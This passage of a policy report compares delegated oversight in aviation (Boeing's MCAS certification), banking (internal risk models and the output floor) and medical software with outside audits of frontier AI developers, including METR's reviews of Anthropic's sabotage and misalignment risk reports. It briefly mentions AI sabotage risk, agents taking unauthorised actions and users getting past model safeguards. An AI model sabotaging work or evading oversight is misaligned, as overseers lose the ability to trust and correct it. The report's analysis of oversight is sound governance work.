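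A system's hazard classification depends on what could happen if it fails, and a more serious classification brings more scrutiny. For MCAS, the classification depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which federal guidelines also assume. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept its assumption about reaction times and didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical. After the crashes, the FAA's acting head acknowledged that it should have been.

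Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The first version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

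Boeing managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the pilot did.

### What the FAA delegated and what it didn't know

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second, which needed corrections, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

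| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a "catastrophic" result | Nothing, because no rule required Boeing to share it |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | The representative's concern never reached the agency |
| March 2016 | The new MCAS could move the stabiliser much further and work at low speed | Some staff learned of the wider speed range, but others didn't |
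| June 2016 | A representative worried that MCAS could activate repeatedly | Boeing made minor changes and didn't pass on the concern |

The representatives had the expertise that delegation is supposed to provide, and they asked the right questions more than two years before the first crash. But their colleagues explained the concerns away. One employee wrongly wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. Boeing also concluded that repeated activation was not a real violation of a requirement. The representatives had no specific duty to tell the FAA, and some may have feared the consequences of speaking up. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

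The House committee also quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that studied the certification at the FAA's request. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. FAA technical staff wouldn't have learned from the certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel believes that if they had known, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document about an unusual feature. That paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically on MCAS.

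The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing had failed to report the scope and potential safety impact of the changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Boeing says it told the FAA about the expansion on numerous occasions and that agency staff saw the new version in flight tests, but watching MCAS work correctly wouldn't show them what happened when a sensor failed.

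The Department of Transportation inspector general's second review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS and didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. A compliance audit could therefore have passed the certification of an aircraft with a fatal flaw. The inspector general's first review, as quoted by the House committee, found that the FAA didn't examine MCAS in more detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification of Speed Trim. The FAA couldn't reliably reserve novel features for its own review if Boeing could describe one as a change to an existing system.

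AI developers also change their systems after testing them. A developer might assess a model that only answers questions, then let it run code and work unsupervised for hours. A regulator could require a new safety analysis whenever a developer gives a model new tools, permissions or substantial further training, even if the developer considers the change minor. It could also require staff who assess the model to report unresolved concerns directly to the regulator.

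### Losing and regaining authority

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash. China, the EU and Canada had already grounded it. The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and said its own staff would review each new aircraft in person. In 2022 it stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 787 because of production quality problems. Boeing kept its ODA, so its representatives continued to do other work for the agency.

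The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes changes after Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Agency staff now approve or reject each new representative that a manufacturer selects. The representatives can speak to FAA certification officials at any time, and companies must investigate any allegations of interference and report the results. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and independent experts review new designs early in the process.

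These changes address many of the failures in the MCAS case, but the representatives still work for the manufacturer, which also investigates interference with them. The inspector general's 2021 review had found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure the representatives' adequate independence. Manufacturers could also influence the FAA's own tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX.

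In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 soon after an Alaska Airlines flight took off. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. The FAA had already taken over issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates from Boeing's representatives, but this didn't prevent the error, perhaps because an inspector at the end of production can't easily see bolts behind a finished cabin wall.

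The following month, a panel of 24 experts that Congress had required in the 2020 act finished reviewing Boeing's safety culture and made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA also found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and at its main fuselage supplier between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had concluded it didn't meet the standards. This happened at least a year after the FAA adopted its policy against interference.

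Boeing paid a fine of $3.1 million, the legal maximum, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of the accident, said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. The FAA's limit on production probably cost Boeing more. After the accident, the agency capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. If Boeing could otherwise have built five more a month at a profit of $5 million each, the limit would have cost it $25 million a month, about eight times the fine. Boeing would have recovered some of this later, since many airlines would have waited for their aircraft.

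The FAA began to return Boeing's authority in 2025. It renewed the company's ODA for three years from June. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that its findings on production quality were comparable to Boeing's. It let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

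Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the aircraft came from the same factories over the same months. If Boeing's representatives had found far fewer defects than the FAA's inspectors, that would have suggested they were too lenient. But the representatives knew the agency was comparing them, and both groups could have missed the same hidden defects. The test was also too short to measure rare errors well. As with the sample of 150 customs declarations, 150 certificates without a missed defect would rule out only error rates above about 2 percent.

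An AI regulator could run a better test by having its staff and the developer's assess the same model without seeing each other's results, then comparing their findings. It could also check whether each team finds faults that a third group has planted in the model.

The FAA has been more cautious about new designs. It certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA says it did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or safety-critical areas. In October it certified the larger MAX 10, which has an improved angle-of-attack sensor. According to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), the MAX 10 was the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 act. The agency has therefore returned a routine check to Boeing while doing more of the difficult design review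 itself.

### The case for and against delegation

The best argument for delegation is that officials who tried to check every part themselves would have less time for the most dangerous ones and would still depend on the manufacturer for most of their information. The door-plug accident shows that a government check can fail too. When the FAA returned Boeing's authority in 2026, it said its inspectors could spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

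Supporters can also point to aviation's safety record. Airlines in the United States had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, although manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. But this figure leaves out the first MAX crash, in 2018, because an Indonesian airline operated the aircraft. The record also consists mostly of flights by older aircraft, so it is weaker evidence of how well the FAA oversees new designs.

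The most serious objection to delegation is that it can gradually deprive a regulator of the knowledge it needs to supervise. Engineers who no longer review a company's work have fewer chances to learn how its newest systems behave, so they find it harder to question the company or judge which tasks the agency should keep. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The international panel warned that FAA engineers reviewing the MAX might have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they hadn't been involved enough.

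That remark comes from an internal survey in which 54 percent of respondents in the certification service said the FAA didn't delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation responded, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. But FAA staff had raised similar concerns before the crashes. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

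Delegation is easier to justify for frequent, well-understood checks, which a regulator can spot-check, as customs officials do with declarations. It is much riskier for a new system, such as a frontier AI model, whose dangers nobody has fully explored.

### Can a regulator demote a firm it needs?

The FAA restricted Boeing but never revoked its ODA as a whole. For more than six years, the company couldn't issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and for part of that time it couldn't raise production above the FAA's limit. Revoking the ODA would have meant replacing the 1,500 representatives. Even if they spent only half their time on FAA work, that would take 750 full-time staff, more than half as many as the entire certification service employs. Without replacements, the FAA would have had to delay new aircraft and changes to existing ones. Airlines have ordered 1,555 of the MAX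 10 alone, so they would have pressed the agency to reverse its decision.

The chance of withdrawal (r in the earlier model) can therefore differ between delegated powers. A threat to withdraw all of Boeing's authority would have been hard to believe, but the FAA could take over the final check of each aircraft because its own inspectors could do that limited job. It could also limit production without taking on Boeing's work.

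Some have proposed an AI regulator modelled on the FAA. Such a regulator could divide trusted status into separate powers. One might let a developer approve minor updates without prior review, and another might let it approve a new model for use inside the company. If the developer hid a test result, the regulator could withdraw one or both powers while leaving its existing products on the market. The regulator could also limit the computing power used to run a new model until the developer fixes the problem.

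The regulator would need enough skilled staff to do the reviews it took back. With so few frontier developers, it might need only a few dozen people, but they would have to understand systems that change within months. The surest way to keep those skills is for the regulator to do some assessments itself, even when every developer is behaving well. FAA inspectors got this kind of practice when they and Boeing's representatives issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks, but Boeing can now issue all the certificates for these aircraft itself.

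## Banks' own risk models and pre-certified medical software

Boeing's representatives judged aircraft against rules that the FAA had written. Many large banks have had more freedom, because regulators let them calculate their capital requirements with risk models they built themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later considered a similar approach to medical software: it would examine a company's methods once, then review its products less closely.

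### How a bank's forecast sets its capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. If a bank funds €100 of loans with €8 of capital and €92 of borrowed money, it can lose €8 before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Owners often prefer to put in less because a smaller stake earns a higher rate of return in good years, so regulators set a minimum.

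Most countries base that minimum on standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Under its first accord, in 1988, a bank had to hold capital worth 8 percent of an ordinary corporate loan, whether the borrower was thriving or close to failure. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own risk estimates to calculate the capital they needed if supervisors approved their models.

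The most important estimate is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. A formula converts it into a risk weight, and the required capital is 8 percent of the loan multiplied by that weight. The example below is a €10 million loan to a company. The risk weights come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which assumes that the bank would lose 45 percent of the loan in a default and that the loan has two and a half years to run.

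| Method | Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | Not used | 100% | €800,000 |
| Bank's own estimate | 1% | 92.32% | €738,560 |
| Bank's own estimate | 0.5% | 69.61% | €556,880 |
| Bank's own estimate | 0.1% | 29.65% | €237,200 |

Halving the estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves the bank about €182,000 of capital, even if the borrower is as risky as before. Small changes matter most for borrowers that look safe. Cutting the estimate by 0.05 percentage points saves €80,000 if it starts at 0.1 percent, but only about €4,000 if it starts at 5 percent.

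Before German supervisors approved a bank's risk model, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, it had to move the whole portfolio of loans to the model and couldn't move individual loans back. It also had to check the model every year against actual defaults.

### Forecasts and defaults in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' risk estimates with what happened to the borrowers. It used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. The sample included 1,603 banks, 45 of which used their own risk models.

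Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, which created a natural experiment. A company might borrow from one bank already using its model to set capital and from another still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could reduce its required capital by reporting a lower estimate.

For the same company in the same year, the estimates of default risk that determined capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. In all five years, borrowers in the portfolios under the new rules also defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, even while the German economy was recovering. The same banks' estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards.

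Behn and colleagues then sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by their reported chance of default:

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the average estimate | Capital per €100 lent, from estimates | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
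| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With accurate estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent. About 70 percent of that shortfall came from the loans that looked safest. This calculation relies on hindsight, and no bank could have forecast the 2008 crisis exactly. But a general failure to foresee it wouldn't explain why banks were more optimistic when that reduced the capital they needed.

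Behn and colleagues think the banks knew that these loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them, an average of 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent for the portfolios still awaiting approval. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on defaults because the register doesn't record interest rates. The researchers had to estimate them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

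The banks could have produced these results without falsifying any records. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate barely changed. But banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more for new loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before. A loan officer who hears that a customer's managers are struggling might leave this out of the model's inputs. Competition can also bias the estimates without anyone intending it. A bank whose model underestimates a company's risk may offer it the best terms and win its business, so each bank collects the borrowers whose risk its own model underestimates.

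Supervisors weren't well placed to notice. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors examined the models one at a time, often with too few defaults to draw firm conclusions, and didn't see the interest rates.

### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' own estimates of the chance that borrowers would default on large American loans that several banks had made jointly. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median of the banks reporting on the same loan, while another's were 69 percent above it. If the median for the €10 million loan were 1 percent, the first bank would need about €662,000 of capital and the second about €873,000.

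Honest analysts can disagree about a borrower, and Plosser and Santos didn't test whose estimates were more accurate. But banks with less capital systematically reported lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a risk estimate about 0.07 points lower. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so permanent differences in their attitudes to risk can't explain it. It was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

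Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower. In Germany the underestimation was greatest for the safest borrowers, whereas Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital lowered their estimates more for risky ones. A wish to save capital could explain either pattern, because a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe loan, but a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount on a risky one. Neither pattern is therefore strong evidence of that motive. The link between banks' own capital and their estimates is more convincing evidence.

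### JPMorgan's new model

Banks also use models to limit the risks their traders take. In early 2012, a JPMorgan investment unit held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank set a limit on the portfolio's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could plausibly lose over a short period.

Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) reproduces the US Senate investigators' account of what happened next. By late January the unit had exceeded its own limit and the limit for the whole bank. Analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the bank hurriedly adopted a new one without the required approval from the OCC, its regulator. The new model immediately halved the portfolio's measured risk, which ended the breach and allowed the unit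 to make substantially riskier trades.

Suppose the limit was $100 million and the value at risk was $110 million under the old model. Under the new model it would be $55 million, so the traders could expand the same positions by about 80 percent before reaching the limit again. The portfolio lost more than $6.2 billion that year. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, the bank later switched to at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012.

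A regulator that blocked every model change would force banks to keep using outdated methods. But a bank that has just exceeded a limit has a reason to prefer a model that shows less risk. A regulator could require the bank to obey the old limit until someone independent has tested the new model.

### Checking and limiting the models

The most direct check is back-testing, which compares forecasts with what happened later. The Basel Committee's disclosure rules include a standard form for making this comparison for each portfolio. Back-testing works well when there are many loans. Suppose a bank reports a default chance of 0.06 percent when the true figure is 0.53 percent, which are the averages in the safest German group. With 5,000 such loans, the bank would predict three defaults in a year and see about 26. With only 100 loans, it would have a 59 percent chance of seeing no defaults, which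 would make its model appear to be working.

Supervisors can also compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. American agencies expanded their data on shared loans in 2009 partly to make this possible. Supervisors don't have to wait for a default to make the comparison, but it only identifies banks whose estimates differ from the others', so it can't detect optimism that all the banks share. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start reporting what they expect other banks to report, which would make their estimates look more consistent without making them more accurate.

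The Basel Committee has since limited how much banks can gain from low estimates of risk. It has set minimum values for some estimates and stopped banks from using their own models for some kinds of risk, as EY's *Output floor* describes. Its broadest limit, the output floor, applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights. The bank calculates this total with its approved models and again with the standard rules. According to the Basel Committee, the total used to set the bank's capital requirement can't be less than 72.5 percent of the standard figure.

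If a bank's loans all resemble the €10 million loan above and it estimates a 0.5 percent chance of default, the model gives a capital requirement of €556,880 per loan, but the floor raises this to €580,000. A lower estimate would not reduce the requirement further. If the bank estimates 1 percent, the model's requirement is higher than the floor, so the floor has no effect. A bank could still underestimate its risk by a large margin without reaching the floor, but regulators would know the most it could gain by doing so.

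### The case for models

The output floor partly brings back the problem Basel II was meant to solve. A bank that makes only very safe loans may have to hold more capital than those loans justify, which gives it a reason to look for riskier customers. Banks also know more about their borrowers than a simple rule can capture. In Germany, the models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers that would default from those that wouldn't, even though they underestimated risk overall. A regulator could therefore use a bank's ranking of its borrowers and set the average level of risk itself from past defaults.

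Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), describes the advantages of simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets regardless of risk. Simple rules are easier to enforce, but they would again treat safe and risky loans alike. A sensible compromise is to let banks use models and add a simple minimum that the models can't lower.

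Countries are adopting the floor at different speeds. The Basel Committee's timetable starts at 50 percent in 2023 and reaches 72.5 percent in 2028. Canada has had some kind of floor since it first allowed internal models in 2008, according to the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, the country's bank regulator. The EU published its version in June 2024. The UK's rules take effect in January 2027 and phase in the floor until 2030, according to PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*.

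The United States plans to go further. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements both with their own models and with standard rules, and must meet the stricter result. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that proposals from 2026 would abolish the model-based calculation. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules. The proposals would also reduce the largest banks' requirements by up to an estimated 4.8 percent, so a regulator can stop relying on firms' own measurements and still lower their requirements.

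### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat. It does so under a 1976 legal framework that Congress designed for physical devices. Software companies update their products far more often than makers of physical devices do, and the FDA worried that its reviews couldn't keep up. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot.

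FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends* lists the plan's four parts. The FDA would first appraise a company's culture and methods. It would then decide whether a product needed review before going on sale and, if so, conduct a shorter review than usual. Afterwards the company would monitor how the product performed in use. An appraised company might be able to sell some low-risk products without any review first.

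An appraisal of the heartbeat app's maker might cover how the company tests new code, handles complaints and fixes security flaws. The FDA wouldn't need to read the same description of these processes for every new product, but it would still have to judge whether the app could detect an irregular heartbeat.

Nine companies took part in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot. The FDA kept the number below ten partly because American law requires special approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) describes how officials visited some companies, met others remotely, and spoke to staff from engineers to customer service teams. The companies volunteered information that the FDA couldn't have required them to provide.

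### What the pilot found

The FDA tested the idea in two ways. In the first, its staff took applications they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a detailed report or, if they weren't expected to look further, a short statement that the company was precertified. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal.

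In the second test, the FDA planned to review new products in the normal way and compare the results with mock applications based on the Pre-Cert approach. It limited this test to applications through De Novo, a route for new types of device, and few products qualified. An approval through this route can also set conditions for similar devices from other manufacturers, so the FDA couldn't confine an experiment to the nine companies. Because every product still went through the ordinary process, the pilot produced no evidence on whether products approved through a shorter review would have been safe.

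The appraisals were more useful. Officials learned more from records of how a company's processes had worked over time than from its written procedures alone. They also found that some information about a company's methods could apply to several of its products. But an appraisal couldn't replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. Those checks were especially valuable for riskier or novel products, and the FDA couldn't yet identify even low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

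Measurement was a problem throughout. The FDA collected 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects and security. But it deliberately began the first appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It also struggled to combine information from different companies. If one company recorded every email from an annoyed user as a complaint, for example, and another recorded only confirmed malfunctions, the more careful company would look worse.

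In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. It asked for new legislation and suggested that it or accredited outside firms could carry out future appraisals with standardised data. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and who felt vindicated.

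New powers would let the FDA demand data but wouldn't make the data reliable. Companies had little reason to distort their indicators during the pilot because no approval depended on them, but a permanent scheme would give them a reason. The German banks' risk estimates became less reliable after the reform tied capital requirements to them, so a regulator can't assume that indicators from a voluntary trial will stay informative once approvals depend on them.

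### Applying this to AI developers

AI developers also design many of the evaluations they use to judge their own models. A regulator could follow the FDA's findings and examine a developer's security, staff training and incident reporting once for several models, relying more on records than on written policies. It would still need to test each model, because every new frontier model is a novel product, and the FDA found individual review especially valuable for novel products.

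A regulator could also require developers to register their tests, limits and exceptions before they see a model's results, and to get outside approval for later changes. JPMorgan's change of risk model is one reason for such a rule. Another is that when xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on a benchmark for lying, xAI said the limit didn't apply to that kind of model.

The German interest rates suggest another way to check a developer's claims. A bank that underestimates risk when it sets an interest rate loses its own money, so the rate may reveal more than the estimate it sends to its supervisor. An AI developer also makes decisions that can hurt it if it misjudges the risk, such as how much access to give an experimental model inside its own network. If the developer describes a model as harmless in its safety report while its security team keeps the model away from important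 systems, a regulator should ask why. The regulator would need access to internal records to notice the discrepancy.

Banks have a great advantage over AI developers because they can eventually test their forecasts against outcomes. The 45 German banks had about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008, and well over 1,000 of them ended in default within a year. AI developers have no comparable record for the severe harms that their safety frameworks address. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of whether their risk estimates were right, and regulators can't wait for catastrophes to improve the estimates.

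Developers could make testable forecasts about more frequent events. Before releasing a model, a developer could predict how often users will get past its safeguards or how often its agents will take unauthorised actions. An auditor could later compare the prediction with a sample of the developer's logs, using definitions the regulator had fixed beforehand. If a developer was repeatedly too optimistic about these events, its other forecasts would deserve less trust, though a developer that predicted them well could still be wrong about a catastrophe.

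A regulator could apply the idea of the output floor to risks that nobody can back-test. It could require certain safeguards, such as strong protection against model theft, for every model above a given level of capability or training compute, whatever the developer's own tests show. Some developers would then pay for protection that their models don't need. But a developer could no longer use a lenient test to avoid the most important precautions.

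## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Even if a regulator requires minimum safeguards, someone outside the company has to confirm that they exist. In 2025 and 2026, developers began to let outsiders review more than their finished products. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out several of these reviews.

### Four levels of assurance

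The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A realistic near-term goal |
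| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a new model, the model fails one, and the developer leaves that test out of its report. An AAL-1 auditor might find mistakes in the other nine tests but would be unlikely to learn about the tenth. An AAL-2 auditor who could search internal records and interview staff might well find it. If managers had deleted the results and told staff to keep quiet, only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident of catching them.

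Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They would give auditors access to staff, training processes, the inner workings of models, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The two highest levels still need research and trials.

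They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a chatbot refuses to help with hacking and conclude that the company controls the risk of cyberattacks well. But the company's engineers might be running a version without those refusals as an agent on the internal network. The auditor's test results would be accurate, but they would not cover this more dangerous system.

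An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would review slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, in depth only periodically, but start a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

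### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. In a pilot report from the summer of 2025, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both the full and the redacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR hoped to see more scrutiny of this kind but cautioned that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

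In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR was much more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

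Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about what the model could do. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A small survey can easily miss a minority view. If 15 people answer and all say no, up to 18 percent of their colleagues could still disagree without that result being very surprising.

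METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Some of this evidence could only appear after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

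A review can also check much less than its title suggests. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But they could check only whether Anthropic's argument made sense, not whether the facts behind it were true.

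### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

Anthropic uses its own models to help develop new ones. If this makes research much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before the company or the government has prepared for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

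METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so its conclusions depend heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

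Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

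That interval understates the uncertainty. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable analyses of the data, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the all-developer estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The data come from tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on vaguer tasks may be slower.

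METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff in informal polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence.

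Both figures could be right. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 60 days of coding and analysis and 40 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times faster, that part takes five days and the whole project takes 45. The project is then only about 2.2 times faster, although the researcher feels 12 times faster while coding and analyzing data.

### What Anthropic redacted

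METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR could state which of its findings depended on redacted material, and it shared its highest-level conclusions freely.

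Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

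This argument is serious because a detailed account of how to make AI research twice as fast would be valuable to every competitor, including careless ones. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Nobody else can check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, or whether another team would have interpreted it differently.

### A threshold that the company judged for itself

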